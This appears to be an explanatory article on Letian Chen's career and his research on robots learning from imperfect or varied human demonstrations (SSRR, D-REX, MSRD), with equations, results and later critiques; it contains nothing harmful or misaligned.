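# Letian Chen: career and research on how robots learn from imperfect human demonstrations

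## Who is Letian Chen, and what problem has he worked on?

Letian "Zac" Chen is a computer scientist who works on robot learning. He earned his doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2025 under Matthew Gombolay, and his public profile lists him as a research scientist at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Most of his papers are on learning from demonstration (LfD), in which a person teaches a robot a task by showing it examples instead of writing a program.

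A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states (where the robot and the objects around it are at each moment) and actions (what the robot does next). An algorithm uses these recordings to produce a policy, the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. Chen's master's thesis, *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2020), describes the usual procedure. A person moves the robot's arm by hand, steers it remotely or performs the task on video, and an algorithm fits a model to the recordings. The robot then tries the task while the person watches, criticises and supplies more data. Nearly all the algorithms assume that people perform the task about as well as anyone could and that they all perform it the same way. Chen's research starts from the observation that neither assumption holds for ordinary users.

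### Education and posts

Chen writes on *Zac Chen*, his page at Gombolay's CORE Robotics Lab, that he graduated from Peking University in 2018 with bachelor's degrees in computer science and psychology, then completed a computer science master's at Georgia Tech in 2020. Gombolay, Sonia Chernova and Harish Ravichandar, all of Georgia Tech, approved his master's thesis in April 2020. NASA, the US Office of Naval Research and MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped fund the thesis.

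He stayed in the lab for his doctorate. Georgia Tech's *PhD Proposal by Letian Chen* (2024) dates his proposal to 22 April 2024, and its *PhD Defense by Letian Chen* (2025) dates the defence of his dissertation, "Personalized, Safe, and Interactive Robot Programming via Human Demonstrations", to 15 April 2025. His doctoral committee included the three examiners of his master's thesis and two members from other universities, Scott Niekum and Benjamin Eysenbach. Niekum, whose page at the University of Massachusetts Amherst lists aligning human and agent objectives among his research aims, co-wrote D-REX, the method Chen set out to improve on in 2020. Eysenbach, of Princeton, co-wrote DIAYN, an algorithm that trains a simulated robot to behave in many distinguishable ways. Chen used DIAYN in his experiments to produce artificial demonstrators with different styles.

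The dissertation abstract describes four projects:

- An algorithm (FLAIR) that builds a stock of prototype policies from different people's demonstrations and reuses them as new people arrive.
- An extension (DROID) to settings such as medicine and Mars rover planning, where the robot cannot practise and has only the recordings.
- A method (SECURE) that lets users define what they consider unsafe and then blocks the robot from doing it. The abstract calls it the first of its kind.
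- A system (ELEMENTAL) in which users explain what they want through demonstrations and language, watch the result and correct it over several rounds.

A year earlier, the last of these projects was still a plan, and in the proposal users would specify their intentions in "either demonstrations or language". The finished project combined the two. It also covered evaluation and refinement, the final stage of the LfD procedure, which the master's thesis had left aside. Chen's work on flawed demonstrations, which first drew attention to him, belongs to the master's thesis, and the dissertation abstract does not list it as a separate project.

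Chen's profile also lists internships at iRobot (the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner), Toyota Research Institute and Waymo, and says he has been a research scientist at Waymo since June 2025. His publications are consistent with this but don't confirm it. In *MAGNIFIED* (2026), Chen, Yiren Lu and colleagues trained a model to plan a car's path from images and text, using Waymo's driving data. Chen and Lu share first authorship, and five of Chen's seven co-authors also wrote a 2025 driving paper, S4-Driver, with him. But the project matches the internship in his profile, and research often appears long after the work is done, so the profile remains the main evidence that he works at Waymo now.

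### Collaborators, venues and namesakes

Gombolay, an associate professor according to the syllabus of Georgia Tech's *CS 7648 Interactive Robot Learning* (2026), co-authored almost all of Chen's robotics papers from Georgia Tech. Chen's other regular co-author in the early work was Rohan Paleja, then a fellow doctoral student. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), which Chen and Paleja wrote with Muyleng Ghuy and Gombolay, introduced the method MSRD and appeared at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction.

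Later in 2020, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay presented *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, which introduced the SSRR method, at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). The same three wrote a short sequel, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021). Chen also contributed to a paper led by Paleja and Andrew Silva on learning scheduling policies from different users, which appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. An undated alumni list from the CORE Robotics Lab places Paleja at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Silva at Toyota Research Institute.

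Chen worked with more co-authors as the lab grew. Sravan Jayanthi was second author of FLAIR (CoRL 2022) and first author of DROID (CoRL 2023). Nina Moorman wrote ELEMENTAL with Chen and Gombolay for ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference. Varshith Sreeramdass led a 2025 ICLR paper on learning from diverse demonstrations, with Chen and Paleja among the co-authors.

The SSRR paper was one of three best-paper finalists, according to the technology news site Synced (2020), and it is listed on the conference's awards page (CoRL, 2020). The prize went to Annie Xie, Chelsea Finn, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues for work on robots that influence other agents.

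Several researchers share his name, which makes his papers hard to count. ML Anthology's page *Chen, Letian* lists nine publications, but two are by a chemist, one on generating molecules and one on predicting reactions. The entry *Letian Chen* in the author database csauthors lists at least 36 papers, including the chemistry and work on attacking spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It also counts some papers twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

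### His stated aims

On his lab page, written in the fourth year of his doctorate, Chen says he is interested in both artificial and human intelligence. His aim is "enabling robots to gain knowledge from humans in hassle-free ways", and he hopes everyone will one day be able to teach a robot without effort. He names two more specific directions in *Letian Chen*, his profile on the site of AI-CARING, a research institute that develops AI to support older adults and their carers. In personalised LfD, he wants to serve each user individually without asking any one of them for a lot of data, by sharing what their tasks have in common. In safe LfD, he wants users to mark which configurations of the robot are safe and which are dangerous, so that it stays within those limits during and after learning. His public record consists of research papers and short profiles like these, where "safe" refers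 to a robot's physical behaviour near people.

### Why not simply write down the goal?

For example, Chen's group used table tennis as a task for a real robot. A Georgia Tech news story, *This Robot Learned Table Tennis*, describes Paleja standing behind a robotic arm and pushing its paddle towards an oncoming ball. Some of his shots fly off the table, and a couple land with a hint of backspin. In this task, the state includes the position and speed of the ball and the arm, and an action is a command to the arm's joints.

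One way to obtain a policy without any demonstrations is reinforcement learning (RL), which improves a policy by trial and error. It needs a reward function, a numerical score $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+\gamma^{T}R(s_T,a_T)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories (sequences of states and actions, each written $\tau$) that result from following $\pi$. The subscripts count time steps up to the last one, $T$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

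Writing $R$ is harder than it looks. Suppose an engineer awards a point whenever the paddle touches the ball. A robot could collect points by bouncing the ball on its paddle and never return it. Awarding a point for each ball that lands on the far side is closer to the goal, but a beginner robot would almost never earn one and so would have little to learn from. In their HRI paper, Chen and colleagues argue that well-meaning researchers can write a reward whose resulting policy fails catastrophically to do what they intended, and that RL has no standard, repeatable process for avoiding this. Their example of a reward engineers write in practice is the one for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which combines forward speed, a bonus for staying alive and a penalty on actions. Each part needs a weight, and a non-expert has no obvious way to choose one. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations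 via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) makes the same point about non-experts. Many people who couldn't write the formula can still show a robot how to hit the ball.

### Copying actions or inferring the goal

The most direct way to use a demonstration is imitation learning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions and needs no reward. In its simplest form, the algorithm picks the policy that gives the highest probability to what the person did in each recorded state. But a slightly faster ball or a heavier paddle can put the robot in a state that no demonstration covered, and small errors then lead to larger ones.

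Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the demonstrations and trains a policy on that. Chen's early papers take this route, on the reasoning that "get the ball over the net" still describes the task after the paddle changes, whereas a particular sequence of joint commands may not. The version he builds on, maximum-entropy IRL, treats a person as likelier to produce a trajectory the more reward it earns:

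$$p_\theta(\tau)\propto \exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

If one stroke earns a total reward of 2 and another earns 1, the first is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely, other things being equal. The algorithm adjusts the reward's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded strokes as probable as possible. Because worse strokes still have some probability, the method tolerates an occasional slip.

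Computing those probabilities exactly is impractical for a robot with many joints. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered a workable substitute, AIRL, which became the foundation of several of Chen's methods. (Justin Fu was later one of his co-authors on *MAGNIFIED*.) AIRL trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given state and action came from the demonstrations or from the robot:

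$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{w}{w+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad\text{with } w=e^{f_\theta(s,a)}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the algorithm learns, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the robot's current policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. In each training cycle, the robot acts, and the algorithm updates $f_\theta$ so that $D_\theta$ better separates human data from robot data. The algorithm then computes a reward, $\log D_\theta-\log(1-D_\theta)$, and uses ordinary RL to improve the policy on that reward. Substituting the formula for $D_\theta$ simplifies the reward to $f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

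Some invented numbers show how the cycle settles. A high ball arrives, the human plays topspin 60% of the time, and the robot does so 20% of the time. Say the learner has reached $w=0.6$ for topspin. Then $D=0.6/(0.6+0.2)=0.75$, so the classifier puts the odds at three to one that a topspin stroke came from the human. The robot's reward for topspin is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and RL makes the stroke more frequent. Once the robot also plays it 60% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is zero: the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. (Real strokes vary continuously, so probability densities take the place of these percentages.)

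### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even perfect demonstrations do not pin down a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the one on the recording. Less trivially, one can take any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Let $\Phi$ be the height of the paddle. The new reward gives credit for lifting the paddle and takes it back for lowering it. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting position alone, and a final term that discounting shrinks towards nothing. The best way to play stays the same, so no recording of optimal play could reveal which reward the player had in mind. This is the problem of reward ambiguity.

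It matters as soon as something about the robot changes. Suppose the learned reward attaches the credit for lifting to the motor command and not to the height the paddle reaches. Fit a weaker motor, and the robot still earns the credit for a lift that no longer happens. Fu and colleagues tackled this by splitting the learned function into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The $h$ terms can absorb the misleading credit, while $g$ holds the reward itself and depends only on the state. They proved that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the connections between states meet a technical condition.

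Their experiments used a design that recurs throughout Chen's work. They trained an artificial expert on a known score, the ground-truth reward, hid that score from the learner and checked what the learner recovered. In small artificial worlds, AIRL recovered the hidden reward. On simulated robots, it did about as well as GAIL, a leading imitation method, when the environment stayed the same, and far better when it changed. The design gives a clean test, but an expert trained on the hidden reward is much more consistent than a human demonstrating with a paddle, as Paleja did.

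### What people do to the assumptions

AIRL succeeds when the robot's behaviour is indistinguishable from the teacher's. If the teacher is poor, the robot therefore learns to play poorly, and the inferred reward makes poor strokes look desirable. Maximum-entropy IRL tolerates slips, but that does not help much here because it assumes that good trajectories are still the most common. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* starts from the premise that the assumption of roughly optimal teaching fails in most real-world situations.

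Teachers can also cause problems when they all perform well but in different ways. In the master's thesis, Chen gives the example of a robot that must cross a grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One person goes right and then down, another goes down and then right, and both routes are equally short. An algorithm that assumes a single teacher may learn one route and ignore the other, or it may average them into behaviour that neither person showed. Chen expects such variety whenever a task is too complex for people to calculate the best solution, because they then rely on mental shortcuts, which differ from person to person. He cites a study by Claude Sammut and colleagues in which commercial airline pilots following a set flight plan still varied so much that it was more practical to learn from one flight and discard the rest. Chen objects to discarding data because modern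 neural networks improve with more of it.

The thesis also mentions demonstrations from different homes and on different robot bodies, but leaves these for later work. It concentrates on differences in skill and strategy, with separate algorithms for each. The algorithms for skill need to judge which strokes are better when a novice and an expert play at the same table, and those for strategy need to keep both strokes when two experts play differently.

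## How can a robot do better than the person who taught it?

To play better table tennis than the novice who taught it, a robot needs to know what the novice was trying to do, but the recordings show only mediocre attempts. People can help by ranking the attempts from worst to best. In 2019, Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and colleagues showed with a method called T-REX that a reward learned from such rankings can train a policy that beats the best demonstration. But ranking is tedious, and people make mistakes. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) used random noise instead of human judgment to produce the rankings. Chen designed SSRR to correct their method, D-REX.

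### D-REX: a ranking made from noise

D-REX starts by copying the demonstrator with behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. It then runs this copy many times at different noise levels. At noise level $\eta$, the robot takes a random action with probability $\eta$ and the copy's action otherwise. Brown and colleagues assume that the copy is better than a purely random policy and that more noise means worse behaviour, so they rank a run with 10% noise above one with 40%. For simulated robots, they used 20 noise levels and five runs at each, which produced 100 ranked runs from one demonstration.

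A neural network then learns a reward whose totals agree with the ranking. If $\tau_i$ is the less noisy of two runs and $R(\tau)$ is a run's total learned reward, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}},$$

which shrinks as the cleaner run pulls ahead. RL then trains a new policy on the learned reward. This policy can beat the teacher because the reward may extend past the examples. If cleaner runs move forward faster, the network learns to reward speed, and RL can look for speeds that nobody demonstrated.

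Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees an improvement on the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal{D})>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy $\pi^*$ and the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. On the right, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from that of $\pi^*$. A worse teacher leaves more room for improvement, which makes the condition easier to meet, but a small error in the learned reward can still make it fail. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per state requires a gap of more than 2 points. A user can't check the condition because it depends on the true reward.

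In their experiments on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. These figures are the best of three training runs per task. On the game Q\*bert, the policy scored about 22,500 against a best demonstration of 850, but it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

### Chen's objection

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay objected that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. Their Theorem 1 takes three runs with increasing noise and total scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. With the outer two scores fixed, the ranking loss is lowest at

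$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

The loss for each pair depends only on the gap between its two scores, so $r_2$ matters only through

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-(r_2-r_3)}\big).$$

The two gaps have a fixed sum, and each extra point of gap helps less than the one before, so an even split is best. If the clean run scores 100 and the fully random run scores 0, the middle run should score 50, whether it had 50% noise or 1%. But a robot that makes one random move in a hundred will often do nearly as well as one that makes none.

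The theorem applies only when the end scores are fixed. If all three scores could move, the loss would keep falling as they spread apart and never reach a minimum. The proof also assumes that the scores can be set independently of one another, but in D-REX a single network scores every state. A run with 1% noise usually passes through much the same states as the clean run, so it will tend to get a similar total. The pull towards the midpoint can also be very weak. With end scores of 100 and 0, any middle score from 20 to 80 keeps the loss within a few billionths of its minimum. None of this affects the simpler criticism that D-REX has the exact amount of noise available but doesn't use it.

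To measure how noise affects performance, Chen and his co-authors trained good policies on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, added noise and recorded the true scores. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, fitted the results with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average under D-REX's assumption was 0.812. However, these policies were well trained, while SSRR has to apply the curve to policies learned from poor teachers.

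### How SSRR works

SSRR first runs AIRL on the weak demonstrations to get an initial policy and a provisional reward, $\tilde R$. It then runs the policy at many noise levels and uses $\tilde R$ to estimate each run's total score.

The estimates are uneven, because the output of a neural network can jump between similar inputs. SSRR smooths them by fitting a sigmoid with four parameters:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta-x_0))}+y_0.$$

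Here $c$ sets the height of the curve, $k$ its steepness, $x_0$ the noise level at the middle of the drop and $y_0$ the vertical offset. With $c=100$, $k=-20$, $x_0=0.3$ and $y_0=0$, a run with 1% noise has a target of 99.7 and a run with 50% noise has a target of 1.8. The ranking loss would have put either of them at 50 in the three-run example.

Next, SSRR trains a new reward network, $R_\theta$, to give each run a total that matches the curve:

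$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau^i}\left[\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T}R_\theta(s_t^i,a_t^i)-\sigma(\eta^i)\right)^2\right].$$

The noise level is not an input to the network, so the network has to learn which features of the states and actions account for the difference in score. It trains on snippets of 50 to 500 steps from runs of 1,000 steps, and each snippet is assigned part of the run's score in proportion to its length. For example, a 100-step snippet from a run with a score of 80 has a target of 8. RL on $R_\theta$ then produces the final policy.

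One weak point is $\tilde R$. AIRL's classifier has little experience of the clumsy runs that SSRR asks it to score. Chen's remedy, Noisy-AIRL, adds noise to some of the robot's runs while the classifier is still learning:

$$L_D=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\eta(a\mid s)}\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\right].$$

The fraction corrects for the noise. Suppose the policy $\pi$ chooses a certain stroke 2% of the time and the noisy version $\pi_\eta$ chooses it 8% of the time. Each such stroke is given a weight of 2/8, or one quarter. The classifier still trains on situations that the policy alone would rarely reach.

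### Results in simulation

Chen and his co-authors tested SSRR on three simulated robots: Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. All three earn reward mainly by moving forward. Partly trained RL policies supplied the demonstrations, one for HalfCheetah, four for Hopper and ten for Ant. They also turned off a setting that ends a run when Hopper or Ant enters an unhealthy position. With it on, the test would have shown little, because a reward of +1 per step would have tracked the true score almost perfectly.

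The table shows each final policy's true score, that score as a percentage of the average demonstration's, and the correlation between learned and true reward, averaged over five trials.

| Task | Average demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy | D-REX correlation | SSRR correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 (149%) | 2,853 (263%) | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 (139%) | 3,298 (292%) | −0.023 | 0.940 |
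| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 (189%) | 3,944 (341%) | 0.621 | 0.970 |

(The paper's introduction disagrees with its results tables in places. It gives the improvement on Ant as 141%, for example, where the scores imply 241%.)

The researchers also trained both methods on the same noisy runs, which helps separate the effect of the curve from that of better data. On Hopper, most of the gain came from the data. D-REX's correlation rose from −0.023 to 0.880 when it used runs from Noisy-AIRL, while SSRR's was only −0.050 on runs from behavioural cloning. On Ant, the way of learning the reward made the difference. With Noisy-AIRL's runs, SSRR's correlation was 0.970 and D-REX's was 0.199.

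### The table tennis test

The group tested SSRR on a real Sawyer robot arm, using a machine that fed it balls at a constant speed and angle. They guided the arm through five deliberately weak topspin strokes that sent the ball narrowly over the net with little speed or spin. The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, at 162 pixels per second on camera compared with 123. It succeeded on 75% of its strokes, while a policy trained with AIRL alone succeeded on 20%.

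The researchers averaged speed and spin over ten successful SSRR strokes, leaving out the misses. They judged spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which topspin increases, and this acceleration rose by 14%. The abstract gives the increase in topspin as 40%, but the only result that rose by that much is the score under SSRR's own learned reward. Gravity accounts for part of the acceleration, so spin may have increased by more than 14%, but the published measurements don't establish 40%.

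The test shows a physical robot improving on its teachers. But people who deliberately play worse than they can may make different mistakes from real beginners.

### Does the curve explain the improvement?

SSRR gets its information about scores from AIRL, which learned its reward by treating weak demonstrations as good ones. Fitting a sigmoid can smooth out random errors in that reward, but if the reward is systematically wrong about how quickly performance falls, the curve will be wrong too.

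Chen's team trained five rewards for each task and kept the one that correlated best with the ground-truth reward. They did the same for D-REX, so the comparison between the methods is reasonably fair. But the policy scores in the table come from these selected rewards, and a person teaching a household robot has no ground truth to select with.

Cui, Liu, Niekum and colleagues (2021) called this selection impractical in *Aux-AIRL* and ran SSRR without it. Niekum later joined Chen's doctoral committee. On HalfCheetah, SSRR scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699 in three repeats. The average, 1,149, is barely above the demonstration's 1,085 and below the 1,873 that AIRL scored alone. SSRR did well on Hopper, scoring 1,917 against AIRL's 1,189.

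The same team then tried other curves in place of the sigmoid. On Hopper, a straight line averaged 2,447 and an exponential curve 2,529, both above the sigmoid's average. On HalfCheetah, they also tried hand-picked curves that were not fitted to AIRL's estimates, and a simple falling line averaged 4,947. When they removed the curve and trained the new reward directly on AIRL's estimates, the policies did worse than the demonstrations on both tasks.

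Three repeats with such large swings are too few to rank the curves. The results do suggest that SSRR works because it forces the reward to fall as noise rises, and that the exact shape of the fall matters much less than Chen's argument implies. AIRL's estimates are also less of a worry, since the method can succeed without fitting a curve to them. But a falling line still uses the amount of noise, so the experiments don't refute Chen's complaint about D-REX. Cui and colleagues caution that both tasks reward running faster, which makes it easy to extrapolate from slow examples, and this applies to their own results too.

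### Accurate rewards, poor policies

In a 2021 follow-up, Chen and colleagues questioned the use of noise to produce worse policies. Random actions do little harm when a robot is idle but a lot during a difficult manoeuvre. They also don't produce some kinds of bad behaviour. A cheetah that moves randomly stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards scores even lower. The new method, S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), instead produces worse policies by handicapping AIRL. One variant gives AIRL fewer demonstrations, another gives it smaller networks, and a third penalises large network weights more heavily. The rest of the procedure follows SSRR.

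The table shows each variant's average correlation with the true reward and its final policy's score as a percentage of the best demonstration's score.

| Handicap | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah policy | Ant correlation | Ant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 46% | 0.941 | 61% |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 399% | 0.816 | 61% |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 644% | 0.741 | 61% |

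The 644% is the highest relative score in Chen's work on suboptimal demonstrations. But on Ant, a reward with a correlation of 0.941 trained a policy worse than the demonstrations, and the other two variants did no better. Chen and his co-authors suggest that lower correlations than SSRR's 0.970 may be to blame. That can't be the whole explanation, because SSRR's correlation on HalfCheetah was also 0.941 and its policy there did well. (They compare S3RR with SSRR's policy scores from 2020, which came from different demonstrations, so the margin between the two methods is uncertain.)

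The handicaps did not always work as intended, either. The method assumes that a heavier penalty gives a worse policy, but AIRL performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 and acted randomly with a penalty of 10.

Other groups also found that a high reward correlation does not guarantee a good policy. In the rerun by Cui and colleagues, the HalfCheetah policy that scored −699 had trained on a reward with a correlation of 0.969. In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), Li, Pan and colleagues obtained almost equal correlations on HalfCheetah from SSRR (0.986) and their own method (0.989), but the SSRR policy scored 1,991 and theirs scored 4,956. Conversely, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (2023), Huo, Wang and Xu trained a Hopper policy on a reward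 whose correlation on unseen runs was −0.624, and it scored 2,809, nearly three times the cloned policy's score.

A correlation measures how well the learned reward scores a fixed set of runs. RL then searches for behaviour that earns the highest reward, which can lead to states that appear in none of those runs. If the network overrates a strange posture in one of those states, the policy will learn the posture, and the correlation won't have revealed the error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes this failure in a different reward-learning method, where the learned rewards were sometimes "hackable" if the training data missed regions that a policy might explore. A high correlation with the true reward is therefore only weak evidence that a robot will behave well, and a low correlation doesn't prove that it will behave badly.

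### Later responses

Two of the 2023 papers kept Chen's idea that the amount of noise matters but went back to ranking. Li, Pan and colleagues trained the network to represent runs as similar or different based on how far apart their noise levels were. Huo and colleagues put the noise difference into the ranking loss. They objected that SSRR has to refit its sigmoid for every environment and has no theory behind it.

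Li, Pan and colleagues also checked the 2020 results by testing SSRR themselves. Their SSRR policies averaged 1,991 on HalfCheetah and 1,477 on Hopper, above the demonstrations' scores of 1,129 and 1,305 but well below Chen's figures. They used different demonstrations and a different RL algorithm, and they averaged over three training runs. They could not get meaningful results from SSRR on Atari games, which they think is probably because it depends on AIRL.

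Some later researchers avoid estimating a reward. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, argue that a learned reward can become a bottleneck between the demonstrations and the policy. They assume that people often aim for acceptable behaviour, as when a novice is content to land a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily. Their method trains the policy directly to beat the demonstrations by a margin on measurable costs such as landing accuracy. This avoids the reward–policy gap but requires a suitable set of costs.

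A skilled teacher may also give a poor demonstration because the controls are limited. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of joysticks that move a robot arm along only some of its axes at a time. The paper places SSRR among the methods for noisy or unskilled teachers and treats the limits of the interface as a separate problem. Its own method rewards progress towards the goal, whatever actions the person used. A real arm trained this way finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for one trained by behavioural cloning.

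Researchers still often refer to D-REX. It is the main inspiration and benchmark for *SPLASH!* (2025), a method for long adversarial tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites it as earlier work and addresses a more theoretical question: which rewards remain possible given a preset limit on how far the teacher may fall short of the best performance?

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise two features of D-REX that SSRR shares. They argue that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks, and that a reward that stays fixed during RL can fail when the robot reaches unfamiliar states. They also observe that real mistakes tend to have a pattern. This is a serious problem for any method that learns from added noise. If a player always holds the paddle too flat, the habit will be strongest in the runs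 without added noise and fade in the noisy ones, so the algorithm may learn to reward it.

The LEOS-IL method updates its scoring of actions as the robot gathers new experience. It learns from several demonstrators at once, estimates how often each acts optimally, and uses a few answers from an expert to determine which actions are good. In one test on Ant, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data came from the optimal policy, yet the trained robot scored about 5,900. Those recordings did contain some optimal actions for the algorithm to find, whereas SSRR's simulated demonstrations came entirely from partly trained policies, so SSRR had to extrapolate to behaviour it had never been shown.

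## How can a robot learn from people who do the same task differently?

A robot that averages demonstrations from skilled teachers who work in different ways can behave dangerously. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of drivers teaching a car to overtake. Some pass on the left and others on the right, and the average steers straight into the car in front.

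IRL has a similar problem. Suppose eight of ten table tennis players hit topspin and two hit slice. AIRL rewards whatever looks like the demonstrations, so it may learn to reward topspin itself and give a good slice a low score even when the ball lands on the table. Training a separate reward for each player avoids this, but each reward is then trained on only a tenth of the strokes, and reward ambiguity gets worse. If the only player always lifts the paddle, "lift the paddle" explains the recordings as well as "return the ball" does. A second player who returns the ball without lifting the paddle rules out the first explanation. Chen's main methods for heterogeneous demonstrations rely on this kind of comparison.

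### Separating the goal from the style

In their HRI paper, Chen and colleagues treated the reward behind each strategy $i$ as a sum:

$$R^{(i)}(s,a)=R^{(0)}(s,a)+\alpha_i\tilde R^{(i)}(s,a).$$

$R^{(0)}$ is the task reward, which all the teachers share. $\tilde R^{(i)}$ is the strategy's own reward, and the researchers choose its weight, $\alpha_i$, in advance. Their method, MSRD, uses a separate neural network for each of these rewards and trains one policy per strategy. In each cycle, the robot tries a strategy, and an AIRL classifier compares its attempts with the demonstrations of that strategy. The result updates both the strategy's own network and the shared one, so the shared network learns from everybody. MSRD also adds a penalty on the size of the strategy reward:

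$$\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big\lVert\tilde R^{(i)}(s,a)\big\rVert_2\right].$$

Suppose a returned ball is worth 10 to both a topspin player and a slice player, and $\alpha_i$ is 1. If the shared network scores the return at 0, both strategy networks must output 10, and both are penalized. If the shared network scores it at 10, both strategy networks can output 0. A preference for topspin can't move into the shared network as easily, because the reward would then fit the slice player worse. For the same reason, MSRD will wrongly treat a habit that every teacher shares as part of the goal.

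To test MSRD, the group needed teachers with different styles and a known goal. They made them with DIAYN, which trains a set of policies alongside a classifier that guesses, from the robot's state, which policy is acting. Policy $z$ earns the reward

$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking $z$ at random. With 20 policies, $p(z)$ is 0.05. A policy that the classifier identifies with 50% confidence earns $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and one that it can only guess at earns nothing. DIAYN alone ignores the task, so Chen's group added the task's own reward. They selected 20 strategies for the inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and two for Hopper, which either hopped or crawled.

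MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward on the pendulum and 0.943 on Hopper. For AIRL trained on the pooled demonstrations, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.89. The improvement for individual styles was smaller. On the pendulum, MSRD's strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.779 with the true preferences, compared with 0.635 for AIRL trained on each strategy separately. This difference is significant on the one-tailed test the group used ($p=0.043$) but would not be on a two-tailed test.

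The test also suited MSRD because each simulated teacher maximised a task reward plus a weighted style reward, the same sum that MSRD assumes. Chen and his co-authors defend the sum by noting that engineers often build rewards this way, but that doesn't show that people's preferences have the same structure.

In a test with people, the group asked ten graduate students to guide a robot arm through forehand and backhand push, slice and topspin strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each strategy, the robot struck 83% of the balls. Topspin was its best stroke, with 90% of balls returned. The learned task reward was also higher for the successful demonstrations (1.476 on average) than for copies the researchers had edited to make the return fail (1.284). They gave no AIRL results on the robot for comparison. Each student first watched a video of the assigned stroke, and the researchers saved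 only recordings that closely resembled it, so the differences between strokes were not spontaneous.

That procedure gave the researchers a label for the strategy in every demonstration, which MSRD requires. A family teaching a household robot would not supply such labels. MSRD also trains on all the strategies at once, so it can't quickly add a new person.

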